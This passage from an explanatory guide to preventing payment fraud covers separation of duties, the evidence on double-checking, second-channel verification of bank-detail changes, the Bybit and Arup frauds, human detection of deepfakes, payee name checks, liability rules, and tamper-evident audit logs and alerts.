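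Their dynamic rule therefore lets a user perform a step only if her job allows that type of step and she has not performed any other step on the same item. To enforce this, the system records on each invoice the name of whoever performs each step. When an officer tries to verify an invoice, the system checks that she may verify invoices, that this one is due for verification and that her name is not already on it.

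A dynamic rule copes better with absences, but it makes each account more useful to a criminal, who can choose which step to perform and then look for a careless colleague to do the rest. It also depends on what counts as one item. If a clerk changes a supplier's bank details and then enters an invoice from that supplier, a rule that checks each record separately will allow both actions. The rule has to treat the supplier record, order, invoice and payment as one item.

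Staff also need a legitimate way to carry on when few people are in. Suppose a supervisor has entered an invoice to help out and is now the only person present who can authorise it. Nash and Poland expect that staff with no permitted way to proceed would borrow a password. They suggest letting a clerk repeat the entry step under his own name, which makes him responsible for it and leaves the supervisor free to authorise the payment. This works only if the clerk checks the entry against the invoice.

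### One purchase under the Clark–Wilson model

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accountants Ernst & Whinney, set out the best-known model of these rules in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, whereas businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. The model's two main mechanisms are well-formed transactions, which let staff change important records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, and separation of duty, which requires different people to perform the different parts of an operation.

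Suppose the firm buys 40 chairs at £150 each.

| Step | Who performs it | What the system requires |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A purchasing officer | The supplier is already on file |
| Delivery | A warehouse clerk, who counts the chairs | An order exists |
| Invoice | A payments clerk | The quantity and price match the order and the delivery |
| Payment | A supervisor | Three matching records, all made by other people |

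A computer cannot check whether 40 chairs are in the warehouse. But if separate people record the order, the delivery and the invoice, the records should be accurate unless those people conspire. If one person performed every step, she could invent a furniture company, record a delivery that never happened and pay £6,000 into her own account.

Clark and Wilson's nine rules also require the system that handles the purchase to identify each user, keep a list of which programs each user may run on which records, and log every change in a file that nobody can overwrite. Whoever edits the list of permissions must not be able to run the programs. A program that takes in information from outside must either turn it into a valid record or reject it.

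Separation of duties works very well against an invoice for chairs that nobody ordered, because even a convincing invoice matches no order or delivery. But in a hijacked-supplier fraud, the order, the chairs and the price are all genuine and only the bank account number is false. The purchasing officer, the warehouse clerk, the payments clerk and the supervisor can all do their jobs correctly and still send £6,000 to a criminal.

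The rule about outside information is the one that could stop an attacker from redirecting a payment by emailing a new account number. The number is outside information, so the program should reject it until somebody has confirmed it by another route. If a firm treats the number as an ordinary field on the invoice form, separating the other steps doesn't protect it from this attack.

### Rules against dishonest staff

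NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) lists separation of duties as control AC-5. According to the text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the control is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". It also requires that staff who administer access do not administer audit functions.

In NIST's control catalogue, dual authorisation is AC-3(2), an optional addition to the control on enforcing access rules. NIST says it reduces the risk from insiders, and suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. The catalogue has similar additions for changing systems, deleting backups and wiping storage media.

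These controls make good sense against theft by employees. Suppose 1% of staff would steal if they could. If the firm pairs people at random, the chance that both people in a pair would steal is one in 10,000. They would also have to find out that the other was willing, and a clerk who proposes a fraud to an honest colleague may lose her job.

Approval by two people can fail against a deceiver because he doesn't need the second person to be dishonest. If the clerk believes a false invoice and vouches for it, an honest approver may well believe it too. This is a common-cause failure, in which one deception defeats both checks.

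Rotating approvers does little against a false invoice, since whoever is on duty reads the same invoice, unless the criminal has prepared a story for a particular approver. Separate accounts are more useful, because a criminal who has taken over the clerk's account must still deceive the approver or take over a second account to release the payment. But to have a good chance of detecting the deception, the approver needs evidence that the criminal did not supply and the clerk did not summarise.

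### What a second check catches in hospitals

The best measurements of double-checking come from hospitals, where two nurses often check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, each nurse works through the details separately. In a primed check, one nurse shares information that may influence the other's answer, for example by reading out the dose and asking whether it looks right.

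*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

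| Type of check, where policy required two nurses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance was very high on paper, but double-checking had no significant association with errors where it was compulsory. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 21% higher. This result mainly concerns primed checks, because the 36 independent checks were too few to judge.

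Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Perhaps nurses paid more attention to checks they had chosen to make. Careful nurses may also have been more likely to ask for a check, and the study did not randomise who did so. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, helps explain why so few checks are independent. The wards required two signatures, and primed checks were a quick way to get them. Nurses had little time and too few colleagues, and they often knew both the patient and the drug. One nurse explained that the dose had been right on Wednesday and was still right today. A payments approver could reason similarly about a supplier the firm pays every month.

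Other evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found in a simulation that two nurses identified more errors than one, although many still went undetected.

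A larger simulation, published in March 2026, tested independent checks directly. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs for two hours, with errors planted among the drugs they handled. Each pair did some single checks and some independent double-checks, in random order. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double-checks caught 77.7%.

Only experienced nurses benefited from double-checking, which raised their detection rate from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double-checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

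### Why two checkers catch less than expected

If each nurse independently misses 33.7% of errors, both nurses should miss 11.4% (0.337 × 0.337), so a pair should catch 88.6%. The pairs in the simulation caught 77.7%, so the second nurse improved detection only about half as much as expected from independent checks.

One possible reason is social loafing, the shirking that Sagan warned of when guards rely on one another. If each nurse's detection rate fell from 66.3% to about 53% during double-checks, and their misses were otherwise independent, two nurses together would catch 1 − 0.47², or about 78%.

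Another possible reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose nobody could spot 20% of the planted errors, and each nurse caught 83% of the rest without any loss of effort. A single nurse would then catch 0.80 × 0.83, or about 66%, and two would catch 0.80 × (1 − 0.17²), or about 78%. These figures fit the results just as well.

The trial provides direct evidence of loafing, particularly among the less experienced nurses, whose detection rate was 26% higher, in relative terms, when they checked alone than when they went first in a double-check. But loafing probably does not account for the whole gap, since some errors are harder to see than others. The psychologists Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey have also studied whether loafing can undermine checks when people do them one after another.

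An employer needs to know which cause matters more, because the remedies differ. Checkers who have stopped trying may improve if they have fewer items to check and must each record an answer. If the available documents do not reveal the problem, more effort won't help, and the second checker needs different documents.

The detection rates found in hospitals can't be assumed to hold for payment approvers. Unlike a medication error, a fraudulent payment request is designed to look convincing. The 2026 trial also had 640 planted errors among 1,160 doses, which gave nurses good reason to stay alert. An approver who sees one fraud in a thousand payments has much less reason to. But most payments can wait while someone checks the contract, and a nurse with a patient in pain may not have that time.

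People required to give a second signature often simply agree with the first signer. This finding is the most likely to apply in other settings, because its causes, such as time pressure and familiarity, are common. Two signatures on every payment therefore show very little about how carefully the second person checked.

### When the two approvers confer

Economists have studied the four-eyes principle in bribery games. These experiments test whether two people will collude for money, not whether the same lie will fool them both.

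In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) ran a game with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A briber could send money to an official, and the experimenter tripled it. The official could reject the money, or accept it and then decide whether to return the favour. Returning the favour paid the briber well but cost the public more than the two of them gained. In some versions, two officials decided jointly. If they disagreed, they voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. Continued disagreement counted as a refusal, so either official could block the deal.

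With one official, 25% of possible deals went through. With two, 47% went through when each official received as much as a lone official would have, and 42% when they split the bribe. If the two officials had each agreed independently at the 25% rate, both would have agreed about 6% of the time.

Much of the increase came from officials changing their minds. When a pair disagreed at first, the corrupt choice eventually won in 72.6% of cases with the full bribe and 52.7% with the split one, despite the veto. In their messages, arguments for making money were far more common than arguments about harm to the public. Had the first disagreement ended the matter, Schikora's figures imply that about 24% and 22% of deals would have gone through, close to the rate for a single official. (Participants might have voted differently under that rule.)

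Two officials are not always worse than one. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested pairs of bribers instead of pairs of officials. Requiring two bribers made no difference when participants played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schikora's participants also played ten rounds with the same partners, under neutral instructions that did not mention corruption, so his percentages are weak evidence of the rate of fraud in a real office.

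His results still suggest that, as a precaution against deception, an approver should record her decision before discussing an invoice with the clerk. A clerk who believes a false invoice will argue for it sincerely, and an approver with only a vague doubt may give way. A refusal should stand until somebody produces new evidence, which does not include a more confident explanation from the clerk.

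### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer with their own keys, so stealing one key would not have been enough.

Bybit's signers prepared and viewed transactions through a website run by another company, Safe. Investigators found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used his access to alter the site's code. The altered page showed the signers a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signers' separate hardware devices did not show in plain terms what the transaction would do.

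All the signers were honest and each had a separate key, but they relied on the same display. Another signer looking at that display would very likely have signed too. Adding signatures protects against stolen keys and dishonest colleagues, but it does almost nothing against a false display.

The RGL250, a much older payment device, handled this part of the problem better. Nash and Poland describe it as a sealed hand-held unit that financial institutions used to authorise payment instructions, with several thousand in use when they wrote. A clerk typed in the payment, and two officers from separate teams confirmed the details on the unit's own small screen. The unit then calculated an eight-digit code from those details and a secret key. The receiving office repeated the calculation, so if anyone had altered the payment after approval, the codes would not match. Opening the case erased the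 memory, including the keys.

The RGL250 made sure that officers authorised the payment they saw, but it could not check whether that payment was right. If the clerk had copied a criminal's account number from a false invoice, both officers would have seen that number displayed accurately. Approvers need a separate source to check the payment details against, as well as a trustworthy display.

### Designing a useful second approval

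A firm should reserve second approvals for a few actions that could cause serious loss. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as in the hospital study, checking 1,000 payments a month would take 107 hours, about two-thirds of a full-time job. If 50 of those payments were large or went to a new or recently changed account, checking only those would take a little over five hours. With fewer requests to review, the approver would also be less likely to approve them out of habit.

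The second person should start from different evidence. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order, and look at her colleague's check only after finishing her own. An office can apply the same idea:

| Action | The first person works from | The second person works from |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | The supplier's request | The supplier's answer to a call on a number already on file |
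| Pay a large invoice | The invoice, order and delivery record | The signed contract, and the date the account number last changed |
| Give an employee payment rights | The manager's request | The personnel record of that employee's job |
| Delete a backup | The administrator's request | The data owner's confirmation that nobody needs it |

An "approve" button makes it easy to approve a payment without checking it. The system could instead hide the account number the clerk entered and require the approver to type its last four digits from the contract. The approver then has to open the contract, and a mismatch stops the payment. This is worth the extra minute for a first payment to a supplier, but staff would resent it on every invoice.

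The software should choose the approver. If the requester chooses, a criminal who has taken over the requester's account will pick whoever approves fastest, and an honest requester in a hurry may do the same. The approver should not report to the person who wants the payment, because a junior employee may find it hard to refuse their director. Nobody should be able to both request and approve a payment by switching roles, and no single administrator should be able to reset both the requester's and the approver's accounts or turn off the two-person rule.

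A clerk who suspects fraud should be able to freeze a payment alone, even outside office hours, because waiting for a second person could take too long, but releasing the payment should take two people. NIST likewise tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring approval from two people when public safety or the environment depends on an immediate response.

A firm can test whether its second check works by planting false invoices and blocking them in the payment system so that no money can leave. Suppose the clerk and the approver would each catch 70% of them when working alone. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 91%. If together they catch only 75%, the second approval adds just five points, and the firm should change the evidence the approver works from before adding a third person. Ten test invoices would be too few to distinguish 75% from 91%.

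### Organisations too small to divide the work

A business with an owner and one bookkeeper cannot give four steps to four people. Nash and Poland report that the RGL250's manufacturer let small branches combine roles by giving one manager two identities on the device. The arrangement relied on other controls in the branch to make any misuse obvious, which might deter a dishonest manager. But a criminal would have to deceive only one person, because the same manager holds both identities.

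When two people handle payments, the most useful division is for one to prepare each payment and the other to release it. The bookkeeper enters invoices, and the owner releases payments in the bank's own app, which shows the account number the money will go to. The owner should also be the only one who can add payees or change their details. Neither should know the other's password, even during holidays. If the owner is away without a phone, payments to new accounts can usually wait.

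An organisation with only one employee can ask someone outside it to be the second approver. A charity might ask a trustee to release payments above £1,000, and a sole trader might pay an accountant to confirm new payees. The outsider needs the contract or an independently obtained contact number to check the request, because an email asking "please approve the attached" will only repeat any false information in the original request.

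If no second person is available, one person can still make two separate checks. For example, she enters a new payee on Monday, then on Tuesday calls the supplier on a phone number from an old invoice to confirm the details before paying. She may still believe the criminal's story on Tuesday, but he now also has to deceive whoever answers the phone. A low limit on payments to new accounts, set at the bank so that she cannot raise it on the spot, keeps the loss small if the fraud succeeds.

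## Checking payments and unusual requests through a second channel

Dividing the £6,000 chair purchase among four people gave none of them a way to tell whether the supplier's account number was genuine. They could tell with a second-channel check, which means confirming a request through a contact route that the requester did not supply.

### A change of bank details, from email to payment

Suppose a criminal has the password to a mailbox in the chair company's accounts office. He reads old messages and learns that the firm owes £6,000, due on the 28th. On the 12th he writes from the real address, in the same thread as the real invoice, saying that the company has changed banks. He attaches a letter with the new account number. He also sets the mailbox to hide the firm's replies in a folder its owner never opens.

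The payments clerk can't edit the supplier file, so she forwards the email to a colleague who can. The colleague replies to the email to ask whether the change is genuine. The criminal confirms it within minutes and thanks her for checking. The colleague updates the file, and on the 28th the supervisor releases a payment that matches the order, the delivery and the supplier's record. Two weeks later the real supplier asks where its money is, and the firm probably still owes it £6,000.

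The colleague did check, but she asked the criminal. A better procedure has six steps:

1. She enters the new details as pending, and the system holds payments to that supplier until the check is complete.
2. She finds a phone number in a record that predates the request, such as the signed contract. If she uses the supplier file, she first makes sure that nobody has changed the number recently.
3. She dials the number herself and asks for someone who handles customer payments. An incoming call doesn't count, because criminals can fake the number it displays.
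4. She asks whether the company has changed banks and has the supplier read the new account number to her. If she read it out and asked whether it was right, a busy person might just say yes, which is the weakness of primed checks in hospitals.
5. She records the time, the number she dialled, where she found it, who answered and the account number they gave.
6. Another person compares that record with the pending change and releases the payment.

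If each check takes ten minutes and the firm handles 20 changes a month, checking them all takes a little over three hours a month. When nobody answers the phone, the payment waits. Paying £80,000 two days late would cost about £53 in interest at 12% a year, far less than losing the whole sum.

Staff should check other unusual requests the same way. If an employee emails to ask that her salary go to a new account, payroll should call her on the number in her personnel file. If a director asks for a spreadsheet of everyone's tax details, the person holding it should call him on the number in the company directory before sending anything.

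### What makes a channel independent

A channel is independent if whoever sent the request could not also control the answer. Several common ways of checking fail this test.

| Way of checking | Who controls the answer | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the email | Whoever has the mailbox | No |
| Call the number in the email or on the new invoice | Whoever wrote the document | No |
| Join a video call that the requester arranged | Whoever sent the link and chose the participants | No |
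| Message the director in the office chat tool | Possibly the same intruder, if one account opens both chat and email | Not on its own |
| Call a number from a record older than the request | The supplier or director, unless someone has diverted the line | Yes |
| Speak to the director in person | The director | Yes |

Calling a number the firm already had on file can still fail to catch a fraud. Many offices take calls through an app that uses the same login as their email, so an intruder in the supplier's email account might be able to answer. A criminal may also persuade a phone company to redirect the number, or the supplier's employee may confirm the change without checking it. For its largest payments, the firm could add a second check, such as asking the purchasing officer to speak to the manager she normally deals with at the supplier.

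A small test payment helps only if someone then phones the supplier, on the number already on file, to ask whether it arrived. If the firm asks by email, the criminal will reply that it did.

Good data on how often call-backs stop fraud is hard to find, so the main argument for them is that they force a criminal to carry out a second deception.

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the engineering company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, it said a secret transaction had to be carried out. The employee had doubts, but China Daily (2024) reports that they faded when he joined a video call and saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues.

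Everyone else on the call was fake. Police superintendent Baron Chan said the fraudsters had used publicly available video and audio to imitate the participants (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). According to the security chief's account in The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*, the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance and did not interact with the employee. They gave him instructions, made an excuse to end the call and sent more by instant message. Over about a week he made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), to five local bank accounts.

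Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* that the thieves had not compromised any systems. Stronger sign-in would therefore have made no difference.

A call to the finance chief on a number from Arup's directory would very probably have stopped the fraud before the first transfer. The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports that the scam came to light when the employee contacted the UK headquarters a week later. If the 15 transfers were about equal, a call after the first would still have saved roughly HK$187 million.

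A second approver in the same office might have helped less, because the fake finance chief had also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video. An approver would have needed to make the verification call herself, or to ask for a contract showing why Arup owed money to five new accounts. Arup declined to give details during the police investigation, so it is unclear whether staff skipped a required check or whether no check was required.

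Hong Kong's police later suggested ways to test a suspicious caller, which the investor-education body IFEC (2025) passed on. Asking for a specific gesture or switching languages would probably have exposed a recording, but a fake generated live might pass both tests. Two of the other suggestions, confirming transfers through several channels and agreeing a secret code word beforehand, don't depend on how the caller looks or sounds. The code word works only if it stays secret, so staff should never send it by email or chat.

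### How well people detect fake voices and faces

Recent experiments suggest that organisations should not expect staff to recognise a fake voice. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, asked 1,768 players of an online game to judge whether audio clips were real or fake. Each clip had an even chance of being real. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, but only 61.3% of those made with commercial voice tools, which a criminal can easily buy. They also mistook 35.9% of genuine recordings for fakes, up from 27.3% in a similar study in 2021.

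In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people a real recording followed by a clone of the same speaker. Listeners thought both were the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group, asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, recognised the clones about 60% of the time. The listeners did not know the speakers. A clerk who has worked with a director for ten years might notice more, but she might also be quicker to trust a voice she thinks she recognises.

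People's confidence in their judgement of a voice is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30, who classified 65.5% of still faces correctly but only 54.0% of voices, where guessing would give 50%. For voices, participants' confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Ivory and colleagues point out that the participants knew to expect fakes, so people may do worse in ordinary life.

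Video is no safer. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), about 118 people, mostly technical students, correctly identified 52.6% of AI-generated clips of people speaking and 76.0% of real ones. They caught only 25.2% of the clips from the most convincing generator, about the same rate at which they mistook real clips for fakes. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, so a live call would offer more clues. Most of the automatic detectors the team tested performed close to chance.

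Only Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used scripts from typical scam calls. Their participants were right 37.5% of the time, but this figure is imprecise because the study had only 22 participants and 16 clips.

Detecting fake voices would be a bad basis for a payment rule even if people were somewhat better at it. Suppose one in 1,000 calls asking for a payment is fake, and staff perform as they did in Müller and Choong's game. They would wrongly challenge about 500 genuine callers for every fake they caught, and still miss 29% of the fakes. The chair fraud involved no fake voice, since the email came from the supplier's real mailbox. A director who has been deceived can also pass on a criminal's instructions in his own voice. Calling the supplier works in all these cases because the clerk doesn't have to judge whether anyone sounds right.

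### When the bank checks the name

Banks used to send a transfer to whatever account number the customer entered, even if the name didn't match. The UK's Confirmation of Payee and the EU's Verification of Payee check whether the name matches the account number before the money leaves. Eurozone payment providers have had to offer this check since 9 October 2025 (Kirchmann, *Verification of Payee*).

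The payer enters a name and an account number, and her bank passes both to the bank that holds the account. That bank compares the name with its records and sends back an answer. According to PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026), the answer is a match, no match, or a close match, and for a close match the payer also sees the account holder's full name. The payer then decides whether to go ahead.

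The check would stop the chair fraud if the criminal used an account in someone else's name, the clerk entered the chair company's name and nobody ignored the warning. A criminal has several ways around it:

- He can choose the name as well as the number. If his email says that "Northgate Collections Ltd" now handles the supplier's invoices, and the clerk enters that name, the bank will correctly report a match.
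- He can register a company with nearly the same name as the supplier and open an account for it. The clerk may see a match, or a close match that looks like a harmless difference.
- He can explain the warning in advance, for example by saying that the bank has not yet updated its records after a merger.
- He can ask for payment to a country outside the scheme.

The clerk should take the supplier's name from the contract instead of the email, and the payment system should hold any payment whose name check returns "no match" until someone has called the supplier. Firms that pay suppliers in batches should also find out whether the check is on, because EU rules let business customers opt out of it for batches.

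There is little evidence on how much fraud name matching prevents. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator says it has extended the service to over 99% of firms that use Faster Payments, the country's main system for near-instant transfers. According to Vixio, the regulator found that the first phase had reduced accidental misdirected payments and kept scams from rising even more, but would not be enough on its own. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much more scams would have risen. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, processed 57.4 million checks between October 2025 and February 2026, and reports a survey in which the public found them useful. Neither the number of checks nor the survey measures how much fraud the checks prevented.

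### Who bears the loss

Banks and their customers have more reason to pay for a control if they would otherwise bear the loss. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers most business wire transfers. If a criminal sends a payment order in a firm's name, the firm generally bears the loss if it had agreed a security procedure with its bank, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith. The firm can avoid the loss if it proves that the criminal did not get access through its staff or systems.

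Courts decide whether a bank's security procedure is commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's size, usual payments and stated wishes, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, lost $440,000 in 2010 when criminals got into its online bank account. It had turned down its bank's offer to require two people for each wire transfer, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company had to bear the loss. The rule gives banks a reason to offer strong procedures and to keep a record of customers who refuse them.

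The rule protects a firm much less when its own clerk believes a false invoice. The clerk has the authority to send the payment, so the order is authorised and the bank's procedure has worked as intended. Article 4A also generally lets the receiving bank rely on the account number alone, unless it knows the name and number belong to different people. A deceived firm will therefore usually bear the loss, so calling the supplier to check the invoice is its own responsibility.

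Since October 2024, payment providers in Britain have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment scams, in which someone is tricked into sending money. The sending and receiving providers share the liability (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). They normally pay half each, so the bank that opened the criminal's account now has a financial reason to look more closely at its customers.

Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation for the regulator, found that losses to scams over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule took effect. From that October, new legislation also let banks delay suspicious payments, so the rule may not account for the whole fall. The evaluation did not cover Confirmation of Payee, so the 21% fall is not evidence that name matching works.

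The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) saw no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious in the first year of reimbursement, which weakens the objection that people who expect their money back will take less care. Victims got back £173 million that year, or 88% of the money lost. That percentage appears to leave out claims that the reimbursement rule does not cover, which made up about 30% of the 269,000 reported.

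The rule does not cover most sizeable employers. It protects individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, so the 500-person firm has no right to reimbursement under it. When the rule began, it applied only to payments within the UK, and victims could claim at most £85,000. A nine-person business that lost £120,000 to a false invoice could therefore be £35,000 short even if its claim succeeded.

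### Calling back the finance director

A clerk may know how to check a request but not want to. In the Arup case, the fraudsters posed as busy senior executives, which made the employee reluctant to interrupt them, and the supposed secrecy of the deal gave him a reason not to ask a colleague. When checking is optional, a clerk has to weigh near-certain awkwardness against a small chance of fraud, and many will pay without checking.

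A fixed call-back rule lets an employee check a payment request without accusing anyone, and if the rule has no exceptions, she doesn't have to decide whether to call. The payment system can enforce the rule by blocking the payment until the call is recorded. Neither a director nor someone imitating him can then order her to skip the check.

The firm's most senior people have to accept the delay even when they are in a hurry. If the real finance director once gets a payment through by shouting, staff learn to skip the call when a director is angry, and a criminal can then get a payment through by impersonating an angry director. It helps if the director announces the rule himself and thanks the first person who makes him wait.

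The rule should include a way to check payments for confidential deals. The firm could name two people, perhaps its head of legal and the chair of its audit committee, whom staff may always consult about a secret payment. If the sender forbids the clerk to speak to either of them, the clerk should not make the payment, whoever the sender appears to be.

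## Audit trails, alerts and reconciliation

In the chair fraud, the firm did not learn that it had paid a criminal until the real supplier asked for its £6,000, two weeks after the payment. The firm then had to work out who had accepted the new account number, and why. An audit trail is a protected record of who did what, when and under whose authority, and a good one would have shown both. Alerts and reconciliation might have revealed the fraud before the supplier did.

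### What the record must contain

NIST's standard control, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires an audit record to show the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. A log that met this standard would record the chair fraud as a change to a supplier's bank details, made on the 12th by an authorised employee from her own laptop, and it would record a genuine change in the same way.

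To reconstruct a deception, an investigator also needs to know what the employee was asked to do and why she believed it.

| Item | What the record should show for the chair payment |
|---|---|
| Actor | The colleague who maintains the supplier file |
| Authority | Her right to change bank details, and who granted it |
| Request | The email of the 12th, with its attachment and technical headers |
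| Evidence relied on | A reply from the same mailbox, and no phone call |
| Approval | The supervisor, and the documents on his screen |
| Action | The old and new account numbers, and the £6,000 payment |
| Time | When each of these steps happened |

When an employee changes bank details because of a false email, the evidence she relied on explains the loss, but ordinary software does not record it. The form for changing bank details has to ask for that evidence, and she should fill it in when she makes the change. A month later she will know that the email was false, and may honestly misremember how carefully she checked it.

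An audit trail is most useful for investigation. Once the firm knows the criminal's account number, it can search for other payments to that account, and for other changes that staff confirmed only by email. Using it to detect fraud is harder, because a person or a program has to read the entries before anybody complains.

Deterrence depends on people expecting to be caught. It may stop an employee who is tempted to steal, but it does little to stop an honest employee who believes a fraudulent email, because she thinks she is doing her job. However, a log can discourage staff from skipping the verification call if they know that somebody reviews the log.

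### Making alterations visible

A hash chain makes it hard to rewrite a log unnoticed. The system stores each entry with a hash, the short fingerprint used in FIDO2 sign-ins, and calculates it from both the entry and the hash before it. *Accountability of Things* (2023) uses this formula:

new hash = H(previous hash followed by H(entry))

Here are three entries from the chair fraud, with invented and shortened hashes:

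| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Colleague enters the new account number | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. Colleague records that she checked it by email | b027 | 61d5 |
| 3. Supervisor pays £6,000 | e84c | 09f2 |

If someone later changes "by email" to "by phone" in entry 2, the stored hash, b027, no longer matches the text. If the forger replaces it with 61d5, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the one before. The forger can recalculate that hash too, but the chain will then end in 09f2. Anyone who noted the original final hash, e84c, on the day of the payment can tell that the log has changed.

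The protection therefore depends on somebody else holding the latest hash. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for biosecurity software, acknowledges that a person who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point. Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without the payment. The outside holder needs to keep the number of entries as well as the latest hash.

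Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect a log with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine start with the same key. After writing an entry, the logging machine replaces the key with a hash of it and destroys the old one. Nobody can work backwards from a hash, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 can't forge the first 500. The trusted machine can recalculate every key from the first and check the whole log.

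Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an intruder controls the machine, he can make it log whatever he wants, and no cryptographic method can stop him deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium he can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

A hash chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written. If the colleague typed "confirmed by phone" without calling anyone, the chain would preserve her false statement. The phone system's call log would be better evidence of whether she made the call.

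Gaps in a log can come from overload as well as tampering. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, found that other logging systems lost 31% to 98% of their data under heavy load, while their own lost almost none. Such losses are mainly a concern for logs of everything a computer does, because payment software writes far fewer entries.

### Keeping administrators away from their own logs

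A criminal who persuades the help desk to reset the IT administrator's account can give himself payment rights, redirect a payment and delete the log entries that show he did it. If the administrator can't edit the log, neither can a criminal using the administrator's account. This also protects an honest administrator, because nobody can accuse him of altering the log to cover something up.

NIST's control AU-9, as given by STIG Viewer, requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to send an alert when they detect any of these. NIST's additions to this control, as listed by Open Security Architecture, include write-once media and storage on a physically separate system.

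The payment system could send each log entry straight to a second store that accepts new entries but doesn't let the administrator change or delete them. The head of internal audit or an outside company would control that store. Switching off logging is simpler than forging a log, so whoever controls the store should also get an alert if entries stop arriving. A small firm could ask its outside accountant to note the latest hash and the number of entries every evening.

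An outside company that keeps a firm's records may have reasons to alter them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's cloud logging service can show whether someone has changed a log, but only if the customer trusts Amazon, which is a problem if the dispute is with Amazon. Similarly, a firm that outsources its help desk should receive its own copy of every reset record as each reset happens. Otherwise, if a bad reset leads to a lawsuit with the help desk provider, the firm may have to rely on the provider's records.

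### Why most alerts are false

Software can search the audit trail for signs of an attack and alert staff. Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector flags 99% of the malicious events (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000
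- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%

At five minutes each, these alerts would take 84 hours a day to review, which is more than ten people's work. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely change the 1% share of alerts that are real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001% would leave about ten false alerts a day and raise that share to roughly half.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument with similar numbers in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed 20 malicious records in a million and calculated that even a detector that caught all of them would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. He believed staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm if the rate were higher.

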